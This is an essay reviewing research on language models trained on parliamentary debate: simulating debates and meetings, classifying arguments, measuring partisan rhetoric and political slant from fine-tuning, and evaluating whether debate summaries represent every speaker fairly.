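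Some of the scores would penalize deliberation. For "political appropriateness", the judge is told to give the lowest marks to a speech that opposes the party's core positions or uses a rival's rhetoric. A Labour member who said that a Conservative argument had persuaded them would score badly on that measure and probably on PSA too. René Rhinow's change of mind in the Swiss Council of States would have looked like an error. A group's mediator has no party to resemble, and wording associated with a party can put off the members the mediator needs to bring together.

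### GovernmentGPT and a debate on ultra-processed food

The ParliaBench models write one speech at a time, while GovernmentGPT writes a whole exchange. Its developer fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.3 on runs of consecutive interventions from Commons debates since 1997, with details of each speaker such as party, location and committee memberships. This should make the model more likely to learn how one intervention leads to another.

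The developer removed members' names, dates and some identifying numbers, hoping to make the model less likely to reproduce bias. But without names, a model can't connect what someone says in one debate with what the same person says in the next, a link that Merrill and Srivastava worked to preserve in their Zoom transcripts. And without dates, it has little evidence that a policy from 1998 is no longer current.

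In *Simulating Policy Discussions with Digital Footprints and Large Language Models*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues compared GovernmentGPT with two general-purpose models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT-o3. They used a House of Lords debate from 26 October 2023, in which a member asked how the government assessed the effect of ultra-processed food on public health and what it would do to reduce consumption. They gave each model the same question and asked for a debate in the style of Hansard, with realistic turn-taking between parties.

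In the simulated debates, each party's share of the interventions was broadly similar to its share in the real one. However, many of the simulated statements took a neutral or unclear position. It is hard to tell how serious this is without the same count for the real debate, because a question to a minister often states no position either. A model could also match the parties' shares while getting every argument wrong, so this is not a demanding test. The study covers only one topic.

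*Beyond Replay*, a poster by Meng, Harvey and colleagues on the same research, includes a short simulated exchange. The tone is right, but two of the four interventions describe the same ten-year obesity plan in nearly the same words, and neither mentions the clear labelling that another speaker asks for. One intervention credits a report to Public Health England, which closed in 2021. Another thanks the Secretary of State, as a member of the Commons might, although the real debate was in the Lords.

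The team hope eventually to add farmers, consumers and other groups, and to build a "sandbox" where users can change the conditions and see how the debate changes. Such a tool would have to model accurately what changes people's minds. Comparing party shares and stances can't test whether it does, and Hansard alone provides little evidence for such a test.

### Whether better imitation brings better exchange

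Merrill and Srivastava's experiments with local meetings come closer to answering this question. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025) to speak as particular judges, councillors and school board members. They compared the fine-tuned models with the same models given only written instructions, which included a profile of each person and examples of their speech. In some versions, each remark also had an action tag, such as "propose motion" or "ask clarification".

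The fine-tuned models imitated real meetings very well. When Merrill and Srivastava showed paid workers two four-turn excerpts, one real and one simulated, the workers picked the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The fine-tuned models also called votes two to four times as often as the others, because many meetings in their training data reached a vote.

Fine-tuning had mixed effects on how the simulated speakers interacted. Merrill and Srivastava had GPT-5 judge how often speakers responded appropriately to questions or requests. The rate rose from about 0.47 to 0.80 for Qwen and by less for GPT-OSS, but fell from 0.83 to 0.66 for Llama. They also measured whether speakers voted in line with what they had said. With action tags, fine-tuning lowered this figure for all three models, including from 0.93 to 0.74 for Llama. Without tags, it rose for two of them. The averages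 cover only three institutions and have wide margins of error, so the individual figures may be unreliable. Fine-tuning made the excerpts nearly impossible to tell from real ones, but it did not consistently improve how well speakers' votes matched their statements.

The simulation's setup may be part of the explanation. The simulated speakers could see only the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, perhaps 750 words, so a councillor might vote without being able to see what she had said half an hour earlier. They also spoke in a fixed rotation, which removed one of a facilitator's main jobs, deciding who should speak next.

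More realistic agents can also be less open to persuasion. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, recorded 697 groups of four Americans who discussed contested statements in pairs and privately rated their agreement with them, from 1 to 6, before and after. They then simulated the groups with LLMs. Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with one another too readily. The standard deviation of their private opinions shrank by 0.34 points, compared with 0.10 for the people. After the team fine-tuned the model to predict what each person wrote next, it shrank by only 0.06, much closer to the human result. This clearly improved the simulation, although errors in predicting individual changes of opinion remained. The same fine-tuning would be poorly suited to training a facilitator, because the model mostly learned how little people change their opinions.

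### RooseBERT

In *RooseBERT*, Dore, Cabrio and Villata (2025) trained a model to analyse political debate rather than take part in it. RooseBERT uses the design of BERT, a much smaller kind of language model that Google introduced in 2018. During training, 15% of the tokens in a passage are hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides rather than predicting the next word. Its training text is 11 gigabytes of English-language debate, mainly from parliaments in Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Ghana and South Africa, together with United Nations speeches and American presidential debates.

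Dore and colleagues made one version of their model by continuing to train the original BERT and another by training from scratch with a vocabulary drawn from the debates. The new vocabulary has single tokens for words such as "bureaucrat" and "deterrent", which the original BERT splits into several. Training took between 24 and 33 hours on eight processors. They then fine-tuned the model separately for each of six tasks, using ten human-labelled datasets.

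| Task | Dataset | Best BERT | Best RooseBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a speech is positive or negative towards a motion | British debates (ParlVote) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Tell whether a speech supports or opposes a proposal | Australian debates (AusHansard) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Find claims and the premises behind them | US presidential debates | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Tell whether one statement supports or attacks another | UN Security Council speeches | 0.64 | 0.72 |
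| Identify the policy preference at issue | British debates (ParlVote+) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Find names of people, places and so on | US presidential debates | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The first two rows give accuracy and the rest give an F1 score, which combines the share of items the model finds with the share of its answers that are right. RooseBERT beat the rival BERT-style models on nine of the ten datasets, and seven of those differences were statistically significant. It gained least in finding claims and premises, and it had no advantage in finding names, which are much the same in a debate as elsewhere.

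Public debates might appear in both the training text and the tests, so Dore and colleagues retrained the model several times, each time leaving out a group of sources. Without the group that included the British debates, the model still scored 0.78 on ParlVote, the same as the matching model trained on all the sources. The score is therefore unlikely to come only from memorized speeches. The result also suggests that a developer can build a useful classifier without collecting every parliament's records.

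The most valuable of these tasks for a group that wants help deliberating is probably detecting whether one statement attacks another, because that could reveal an objection nobody has answered. Attack was also the hardest class for both RooseBERT and its closest rival in the presidential debates, where people had labelled 21,689 relations as support and only 3,835 as attack.

RooseBERT was compared only with small LLMs, none newer than 2025: Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano. With up to three examples in the prompt, they did little better than chance on ParlVote. After fine-tuning, Mistral scored 0.79 there, nearly matching RooseBERT, and Llama beat RooseBERT 0.68 to 0.63 at classifying relations in the presidential debates. These results show that RooseBERT performs well for its size and takes little compute to run, but not that it would beat a leading LLM from 2026.

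### Analysing, simulating and facilitating

The evidence best supports using models trained on parliamentary speech to find and label what people have already said. Developers can check the labels against human judgements, and training RooseBERT on debates clearly improved its performance on several labelling tasks. An accuracy of 0.80 is useful for searching thousands of speeches, where a researcher can tolerate errors. It is less reassuring in a meeting of ten, where the software would misread two people on average.

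Models trained on meetings can simulate their style and procedure, which could help a council rehearse a new agenda or train a clerk. There is much less reason to trust their forecasts of what a group would conclude. Newer general-purpose models have trouble with this too. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 59% of the real panel chose one option, compared with 44% of the GPT-6-sol agents that took a side after three rounds of debate. Agents built from individual legislators' votes and speeches might do better.

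Facilitation means helping the people in a discussion. None of these projects put a model into a live meeting, so they provide no direct evidence that training on parliamentary speech makes a model a better facilitator. A classifier might still help indirectly by alerting the chair that nobody has answered the question about camera images. Teaching a model when to interrupt, and how to make its point without seeming to take sides, would require examples of people doing this well. Developers could look for examples by using action tags to search the meetings for requests for clarification. But someone would still have to judge whether each request helped, and the meeting's participants are best placed to do that.

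## Partisan rhetoric and how a model picks it up

A mediator for the committee of ten has to report each objection without partisan rhetoric, which is the wording, emphasis and attacks that mark a speaker's party, as distinct from the speaker's position and reasons. This may be difficult for a model trained on parliamentary speech, because politicians often put their reasons in terms that signal which side they are on. The invented examples below state two objections to the car charge, first plainly and then as a party politician might.

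| Objection | Plain version | Party-marked version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | "Cleaners who start at five have no bus, so the charge would cost them £60 a month." | "This stealth tax on hard-working families would take £60 a month from cleaners who start at five and have no bus." |
| Cost | The same sentence | "After years of cuts to our buses, this regressive charge would take £60 a month from cleaners who start at five and have no bus." |
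| Cameras | "The cameras would record every driver, and we don't know when the council would delete the images." | "The nanny state wants to spy on every law-abiding driver, and we don't know when it would delete the images." |

A British listener would probably place "stealth tax" on the right and "regressive" on the left, although both speakers oppose the charge for the same reason. If a mediator dropped "stealth tax on hard-working families", the committee would lose nothing it needs to consider. Dropping "after years of cuts to our buses" is riskier because the phrase criticises whoever made the cuts but also explains why the cleaners have no bus and suggests that the council could restore one.

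Opposing the charge is a position, not rhetoric, even if everyone in one party holds it. Emphasis is harder to classify. A member who talks only about cost may care most about cost, and her emphasis is partisan only if her party habitually does the same. Framing means presenting an issue in terms of one aspect, such as treating the charge as a tax rather than a health measure, and people with no party do this too. Hostility can also be nonpartisan. "Whoever designed this has never set an alarm for four in the morning" is rude, but it would not help anyone guess how the speaker votes.

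Researchers often blur the distinctions between party, ideology and attitude because party membership is easier to look up than ideology. *Sentiment and position-taking analysis of parliamentary debates* (2019), a literature review, notes that some studies use party as a stand-in for ideology, while others infer a speaker's ideology from their attitudes to particular topics.

### Measuring partisanship in Congress

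Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, quantified the listener's guess. They counted two-word phrases in the record of US congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016. After they removed procedural and very rare phrases, 508,352 different phrases remained, which members had spoken 287 million times in total.

Imagine a listener who knows how often each party uses each phrase but has no idea which party the speaker belongs to. Let R be the share of Republicans' phrases that a given phrase accounts for, and D the same share for Democrats. On hearing the phrase, the listener should put the probability that the speaker is a Republican at

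ρ = R ÷ (R + D)

Partisanship, π, is the probability that the listener can expect to assign to the speaker's true party after one phrase. It averages over the two parties and adds up over all phrases:

π = ½ × Σ(R × ρ) + ½ × Σ(D × (1 − ρ))

Suppose members could say only "death tax" or "estate tax", and Republicans chose "death tax" 80% of the time and Democrats 20%. Then ρ is 0.8 for "death tax" and 0.2 for "estate tax", and π is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. π would be 0.5 if the parties spoke identically and 1 if they shared no phrases.

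Estimating π directly from the phrase frequencies in the record overstates partisanship. If one Republican says a phrase once and nobody else does, the calculation treats it as perfectly Republican, even though a Democrat might have been just as likely to say it. There are half a million phrases, most of them uncommon, so these errors add up. Gentzkow and colleagues measured the effect by assigning members to parties at random, which makes the true value 0.5, and the estimate still came out far higher. The error also changed with the amount of speech in each session, which made past language wrongly appear more partisan than today's.

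In one of their corrections, they judge each member's phrases using only what other members said, so that a personal habit isn't mistaken for party language. In their preferred method, they assume that party makes no difference to a phrase unless the data provide good evidence that it does. They also account for regional differences, since Southerners may share expressions unrelated to party. When they assigned parties at random, both methods gave results close to 0.5.

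After hearing a one-minute speech (about 33 phrases) in 1873–75, a listener would, on average, have assigned a 54% probability to the speaker's true party. That figure had risen only to 57% by 1989–90, but it reached 73% by 2007–09. The sharp rise began with the 1994 election, when Republicans took control of Congress and consultants such as Frank Luntz were testing which phrases worked best on voters. Gentzkow and colleagues think this new kind of political marketing is a likely cause, though they can't prove it. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same topic rather than choosing different topics.

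Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, found a similar pattern with a method that doesn't use party membership. It places senators on a scale by how their wording differs on the same topics. The gap between the parties grew rapidly from the early 1990s, peaked around 2010 and then narrowed slightly. Because they used speeches that Gentzkow's team had already processed, the similar result is stronger evidence for that team's method than for its data.

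A phrase can reveal a speaker's party without being partisan rhetoric. In 2015–16, "climate change" made up an estimated 94 of every 100,000 phrases from Democrats and 23 from Republicans, so a listener who heard it could be about 80% sure that the speaker was a Democrat. But it is also the ordinary name for the subject. A developer who deleted every phrase that revealed a party would also delete much of what the parties disagree about. A list of such phrases would also go out of date. For example, "American people" was a Democratic phrase in 2007–08 and a Republican one in 2015–16.

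### Recovering party from whole speeches

Touché, an annual competition in analysing arguments, set a similar test in many languages. Entrants had to predict from ParlaMint speeches whether the speaker's party was on the left or the right, and whether it was in government. *Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates* (Jiremalm and Palmqvist, 2024) describes the winning entry of 2024, which combined three fine-tuned language models. Its F1 score, averaged over the two possible answers, was 0.79 for left or right and 0.83 for government or opposition. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 0.56 and 0.64.

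These scores are hard to interpret because of how the speeches are labelled. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024), which describes the dataset, notes that a speaker's party and identity almost always go together with the ideology label. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising speakers from their favourite subjects. To discourage this, the organisers tested left-right predictions on speakers who were absent from the training data, which made the test harder. Jiremalm and Palmqvist's best single model scored lower on the test than the 0.89 it had reached on their own validation data, although they attribute the drop partly to a different mix of parliaments.

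For the government task, the organisers tried to test speakers who had appeared in the training data in the opposite role. The high score therefore suggests that being in government changes how a person talks. This matters when the training data covers a short period. Labour was in opposition throughout the years that *ParliaBench* covers, so a model trained on that dataset can't learn which of Labour's habits are specific to the party and which are common to any opposition party.

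### How slant could reach a mediator

Unequal speaking time is the simplest way for a model to pick up partisan rhetoric. In *ParliaBench*, for example, Conservative speeches outnumber Labour ones by more than two to one. Some evidence suggests that existing models already handle some parties' language better than others'. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured the probability that ten versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, from 2024 and 2025, assigned to texts from different parties. Using manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five party families from 0 (least probable) to 4 (most probable), so equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, and nationalists and the radical right between 0.4 and 0.8.

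They did not establish that the amount of training text caused the difference. A party may also be hard to predict because it says more unusual things, which would not be a flaw in the model. But the models also tended to do worse at translating speeches from the parties whose speeches they gave lower probability. This is a concern for a mediator, because restating a member's objection in neutral words is similar to translating it.

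Copying one side's wording is a more direct route, and researchers have studied it for longer. In early studies, they mostly gave models questionnaires. Lerner and Yvon count Feng and colleagues (2023) among several teams that used English surveys designed for people and found that chatbots leaned left. Later studies showed that small changes in a question could change the answers. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on openly political text also changed the views it expressed on other subjects.

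Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) show in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that training text need not be openly political to shift a model's politics. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, using one set of answers that favoured free markets and another that leaned left. Both sets were in dry academic prose, and the instructions for writing them ruled out parties, politicians and partisan vocabulary. They then asked the fine-tuned models about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another model place the replies on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. On average, the free-market answers moved the model 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Even training on answers to 62 practical questions, about matters such as pricing and investment, produced about three-quarters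 of the effect.

The size of the shift depends on the model and the measure. Gemma 3 12B moved by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, and GPT-4.1 also changed little on a survey-based test that needed no judge. But the shifts were consistent in direction, so deleting phrases like "stealth tax" from the training data would not be enough to prevent them. A model can apparently pick up a political outlook from which considerations the answers emphasize.

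The style of the training text alone can also affect a model's behavior. Graham and colleagues wrote accurate answers about food safety, then rewrote them in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content but contrasting "pure" food with "compromised" food. After fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, GPT-4.1's score for pushing back against users who expressed dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. This is the closest to a test of rhetoric with the reasons held constant, though the experiment wasn't political.

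Labeling every training speech with its speaker's party could also do harm, because the model learns which arguments usually go with which party. Suppose that one of the two members worried about shift workers belongs to a green party. A mediator that knows this might report that she supports the charge, because greens usually do. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identifies a single direction in a model's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text of each kind, a score along this direction would rank them correctly 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the component along this direction while the model was writing changed what it wrote. A party label could therefore affect a model's output by acting on such a direction. A direct test would train the same model with and without labels and compare how it reports members who disagree with their party.

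The evidence is thinnest on whether models learn to treat attacks as a normal way to reply. The record contains attacks, some of them planned. Hofmarcher and colleagues recount how Luntz encouraged Republicans to use words such as "corrupt", "greed" and "hypocrisy" about Democrats. A model trained to predict the next speech in such debates will learn that these words are likely in a reply. However, Graham and colleagues trained on separate questions and answers, so their results don't show what a model learns from a hostile exchange. A mediator is unlikely to call anyone corrupt, but it might write that supporters of the charge "pointed out" its benefits while opponents "claimed" it had costs.

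### Testing for even-handedness

AI companies had political as well as technical reasons to publish tests for political bias. In July 2025 a US executive order sought to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it was unclear how companies could comply, as Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their methods that autumn.

Anthropic wants its Claude models to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It tests this with Paired Prompts, which are opposing requests on the same topic. One pair, given in eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that the Act weakens it. A grading model compares the two replies. Anthropic also checks whether the model acknowledges opposing perspectives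 and how often it refuses to answer.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test based on more realistic conversations. According to MediaPost, when bias appeared, the model usually gave political opinions as its own, covered one side more than the other, or used emotional language that amplified the user's slant. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest in these two sets of results, so the methods now matter more than the scores.

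These methods depend heavily on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes having GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Anthropic also accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes.

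A model's political leaning can also vary with the language it is used in. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models in 14 languages and found that they leaned furthest towards the libertarian left in English. A test in English may therefore not show how a model will lean when a council uses it in Welsh or Turkish.

A mediator could also pass a paired test and still be full of partisan rhetoric. If it wrote "stealth tax" for one side and "war on clean air" for the other with equal care, it would treat them evenly but leave the committee no better off. Paired tests also assume two sides, but the committee has one group of supporters and two groups of objectors who want different things.

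A more suitable test could use the sentences in the table at the start. A developer would give a mediator the same discussion several times, changing only whether the objection to the cost appears in plain, right-marked or left-marked form. The group statement should give the objection the same substance and prominence each time. If the statement includes a discount for the cleaners when the objection uses "stealth tax", but only a passing mention of them when it uses "regressive", the model has responded to the rhetoric. The developer would need repeated runs to separate this effect from ordinary variation between drafts.

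### Which remedies work

Balanced sampling, or training on equal amounts of text from each party, addresses unequal speaking time but can discard most of the record. Limiting every affiliation in *ParliaBench* to the Greens' 1,992 speeches would leave at most 21,912 of 447,778 speeches, or less than 5%. It is also hard to say what balance should achieve. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a balanced set of economics answers and found that this moved it to the right. They conclude that balanced economics may still have right-leaning implications. It is also possible that the model began left of centre and the balanced answers moved it closer to the middle.

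Mixing in unrelated material is a weaker form of the same idea, which helps but isn't something a developer could rely on. When Graham and colleagues combined their economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data, about half of the left-leaning model's shift remained, and it was still significant in all ten subject areas they checked. The right-leaning model's shift was still significant in only two.

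Removing names from speeches may stop a model from tying an argument to a well-known politician, but the Touché classifiers still recovered party orientation from speeches without names. Anonymous speaker codes can also reveal which speeches came from the same person. Jiremalm and Palmqvist noticed that about 23% of the speeches in the left-right test also appeared, with speaker codes, in the training data for the government task. By matching the texts, they could group speeches by speaker and raise their score from 0.785 to 0.795. The gain was small, but the method was easy, and anyone can search a public record such as Hansard for a sentence and find out who spoke it.

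Rewriting speeches as plain claims goes further because it changes the text itself. The best available evidence comes from a Touché team with a different aim. *DEMA²IN at Touché* (Callac, Bosser and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the main events mentioned in each speech, then predicted the speaker's orientation from those events alone. On British speeches, this approach had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the organisers' baseline, which used the full text, and 0.83 for the best entry. Reducing speeches to events thus removed some clues to party but left many, presumably because parties choose to mention different events.

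Graham and colleagues similarly found that rephrasing the economics answers in the tone of an ordinary chatbot, while keeping the content, reduced the political shift but did not eliminate it. Plain rewriting therefore seems worth doing, especially to remove attacks. But it can't remove a slant in the choice of facts, and the rewriting model may add its own.

The remaining option is to leave the records out of training and supply relevant passages when the mediator needs them. Graham and colleagues provide indirect support for this. They put five of their slanted question-and-answer pairs into the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. On economics, this produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had, but on other subjects the effect was generally much smaller. Their prompt also told the model to answer as the examples did. A mediator would receive speeches as evidence and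 be told to report them, so its own views might shift even less, although the study did not test this.

Members could also check the passages, as civil servants can with Parlex, but the software that selects them can be biased too. A search for speeches about road charging might return eight from the governing party and one from anyone else, because ministers spoke most. OpenAI's test would not detect this bias, because it does not cover web search or the selection of sources. A developer would have to check the search results separately, for example by counting the distinct objections in them. Even so, retrieving passages is the most promising of the four remedies, because it avoids teaching the model to speak like a politician.

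### What plain language can remove

A serious objection to cleaning up rhetoric at all is that it may erase the way a minority speaks. Suppose a member who opposes the charge says, "We clean your hospital at five in the morning, and you want to fine us for getting there." A plain version might read, "Some low-paid workers would face higher travel costs." This keeps the point about cost but loses the complaint that the city is mistreating people who serve it. A discount might address the cost but leave that complaint unresolved.

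Automatic filters could make this worse. Gentzkow and colleagues list "African American", "voting rights" and "gun violence" among the most Democratic phrases of 2015–16. For 1887–88, when the parties' positions on race were very different from today's, they list "colored men" among the most Republican phrases. A filter that removed the phrases most revealing of party would have made it harder to talk about racial equality in either period.

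The statistical problem with rare phrases also occurs in small groups. Only one member of the committee objects to the cameras, so almost anything she says about them will look distinctive. Software that treats distinctive words as rhetoric would flag her far more often than the seven supporters, who share a vocabulary. Lerner and Yvon's results suggest that a rewriting model could make this worse by replacing improbable wording with more familiar wording. The same mechanism could affect anyone whose way of speaking is rare in the training data, but this is an extrapolation, since they studied political parties, not ethnic or linguistic minorities.

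All this suggests that speakers should decide which of their words are decoration, even though "nanny state" is still not worth preserving in a group statement. A mediator could show each member the plain version of their objection beside the original and let them restore anything it had lost. That is manageable with ten people in a room, but a developer who rewrites half a million old speeches for training can't ask the speakers, and would have to rely on a model's judgement about which words mattered to them.

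## Faithful summaries of a debate

Summarising is one of the more promising uses of parliamentary records, because the summary can be checked against the transcript. A faithful summary preserves who argued what and the balance of reasons for and against. A summary can therefore fail by misstating a claim, attributing it to the wrong person, or giving it too much or too little weight. The invented summaries below all describe the committee's debate on the car charge.

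| Summary | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Seven members supported the charge because it would clean the air. Two opposed it because it would cost low-paid shift workers too much, and one because the cameras would record drivers." | None |
| The same, but ending "and one because the cameras would cost too much." | Wrong claim |
| The same, but with "Two opposed it because the cameras would record drivers, and one because it would cost low-paid shift workers too much." | Wrong speakers |
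| Four sentences on air quality, then "Some members raised concerns about wages and cameras." | Wrong balance |

Balance is the hardest of these to define. The seven supporters share one reason, air quality, and the three opponents have two. A summary that gave each member equal space would therefore spend 70% of its length on air quality, while one that gave each reason equal space would spend only a third. A newspaper reader may want to know how many people held each view, but a member drafting an amendment needs to know every objection, so an evaluator has to choose between these standards before scoring summaries.

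### Why similarity scores fall short

ROUGE-2, a common measure, counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with its source. Swapping the two objections in the table changes very few of these sequences, so the score barely changes. BERTScore allows for more paraphrase because it compares token embeddings, pairing each token with the most similar one in the other text. Precision measures how closely the summary's tokens match tokens in the source, and recall measures the reverse, but neither measures whether the summary attributes each statement to the right speaker.

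*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, by Eoghan Cunningham, James Cross and Derek Greene, uses a toy debate about office spending to illustrate the problem of summarizing faithfully. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The paper's own method scores each speaker separately.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, by speaker |
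|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Reverses John's and Paul's opinions | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Omits Ringo | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard measures rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses the positions of two of the three speakers. Scoring by speaker ranks the paraphrase above the wrong summaries, but by only 0.05 or 0.06.

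Similarity scores are also poor at detecting a loss of balance. If six members make the same objection, one sentence in the summary can match all six speeches, so recall stays high even if the rest of the summary is about something else.

Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, tested how well such scores match human judgement, using 87 summaries of long legal opinions that two legal experts had rated for coverage of the main arguments. The correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.54 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 0.52 for BERTScore. Elaraby and Litman also split each argument into small facts and asked an LLM whether the summary included each fact, omitted it or got it wrong. This method matched the experts somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.59 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.64 with a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. By this measure, the best of eight small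 open-weight models from 2024 scored 0.73 for coverage of the main arguments, compared with 0.98 for summaries written by people.

Asking an LLM to grade a whole summary is a riskier shortcut. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a benchmark with 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and 4,500 human judgements of summaries. General-purpose LLM judges agreed only weakly with people, so the team trained its own judge on the human ratings and used it to compare summaries from 18 LLMs. The summaries consistently underrepresented minority views.

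### Recovering each speaker from the summary

Cunningham, Cross and Greene's method tests how much of each speaker's contribution a reader could recover from the summary alone. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises the whole debate.
2. Another model, Qwen3 30B, receives the summary and one speaker's name, but not the transcript. It sets out the issue, position, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker.
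3. BERTScore compares this reconstruction with the speech itself.
4. The process repeats for every intervention, so that the team can compare scores by speaking order, language and party.

If a summary credits Paul with John's opinion, the reconstruction of Paul's speech will resemble John's, and Paul's score will fall. If it omits Ringo, the reconstruction of his speech will be empty and he will score zero. Low recall suggests that the summary left out much of what a speaker said, while low precision suggests that it attributed to them things they did not say. By this standard, a summary is fair if every speaker's speech can be reconstructed from it equally well, whatever their party and whenever they spoke.

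The 50 European Parliament debates in the study involved 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models from 2024 and 2025 summarised each debate in four ways. In the first, a flat summary, the model summarises all the speeches in one step. The second adds an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers". In the third, which has one layer, the model first summarises each speech under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations) and then combines these notes. The fourth adds a second layer, in which the model writes separate summaries of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from all the speeches before it writes the final text. Each model used all four methods on both the official English translation and the original-language speeches, which produced 2,000 summaries.

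The team used regression to estimate how a speaker's score depended on when they spoke. The next table shows what their published coefficients imply for a speaker at the start, halfway through and at the end.

| Model | Flat: start | Flat: middle | Flat: end | Two layers: start | Two layers: middle | Two layers: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
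| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In flat summaries, the Claude models strongly favoured early speakers. Phi-4 and Gemma favoured late speakers and left out many who spoke in the middle. Ministers and party spokespeople often speak early in parliamentary debates, so a model that favours early speakers will tend to favour senior members.

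Asking for equal attention did not significantly reduce the bias in any model. It also lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate, including a drop from 0.50 to 0.32 at the start. Summarizing in two layers made the scores more equal for all five models, but partly by representing early speakers less well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the score at the start fell by 0.09, while the score in the middle rose by only 0.03. The choice of model mattered more than layering. A flat summary by GPT-5 represented speakers in the middle much better than a two-layer summary by Claude Sonnet 4.

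A single layer could widen the gap between the scores for the end and the middle of the debate. For Phi-4, the coefficients imply that it raised the score at the end from 0.19 to 0.55 and left the middle at 0.08, probably because the model still had to combine a long list of notes in speaking order. Developers who adopt layering should therefore test the exact version they plan to use.

### Language and party

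Speakers of languages with less text online also tended to score lower, although speaking order had a larger effect. Layering did little to help them, and their scores stayed lower even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The team suggests that those translations may have lost information because translators often worked through a third language. The scoring may also contribute, because it compares an English reconstruction with a speech in its original language, and the embedding model may handle languages such as Estonian less well.

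To keep speaking order from distorting the comparison between parties, the team estimated each group's score for a speech in the middle of a debate. The Claude models represented left-of-centre groups better than other groups. Phi-4 did too, but this showed only in its layered summaries, because its flat summaries left out too many people of every party. The gap was mainly in recall, with summaries including more of what left-of-centre members said rather than misreporting their opponents.

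The party comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for language or speech length, so it is too early to conclude that the models are biased towards left-wing arguments. If members of one group tend to give short speeches with a single clear proposal, a model may summarise those speeches better whatever the members' politics.

### How far to trust the reconstructions

The whole evaluation relies on models to judge other models' work, so the team checked the reconstruction step. Four models reconstructed the same 147 interventions, and the resulting scores correlated between 0.74 and 0.86. Three human experts also examined Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% correct.

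These checks show that Qwen3 can reliably find what a summary attributes to a speaker, but not that BERTScore then measures faithfulness well. Nobody asked people to compare the reconstructions with the original speeches, so we don't know whether a reader would notice the difference between 0.17 and 0.26. "I support the proposal" and "I oppose the proposal" also have similar embeddings, so BERTScore may penalize a reversed position too little. The evidence is strongest for speakers whom a summary omits entirely, because an empty reconstruction needs little interpretation.

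### Argument graphs

A summary could represent every speaker equally well and still drop the best objection to a particular provision. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a summary preserves the balance of arguments by turning the debate and its summary into graphs. Each argument and each provision of the text under debate is a point in the graph, and arrows show which arguments support or attack a provision or another argument.

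Every point has a base score between 0 and 1. Provisions start at 0.5, which is neutral, and arguments start at 0.2, a value that gave reasonable results in early trials. The supporters of a point combine into a total, S, and its attackers into a total, A. Two arguments with strengths a and b combine as

a + b − a × b

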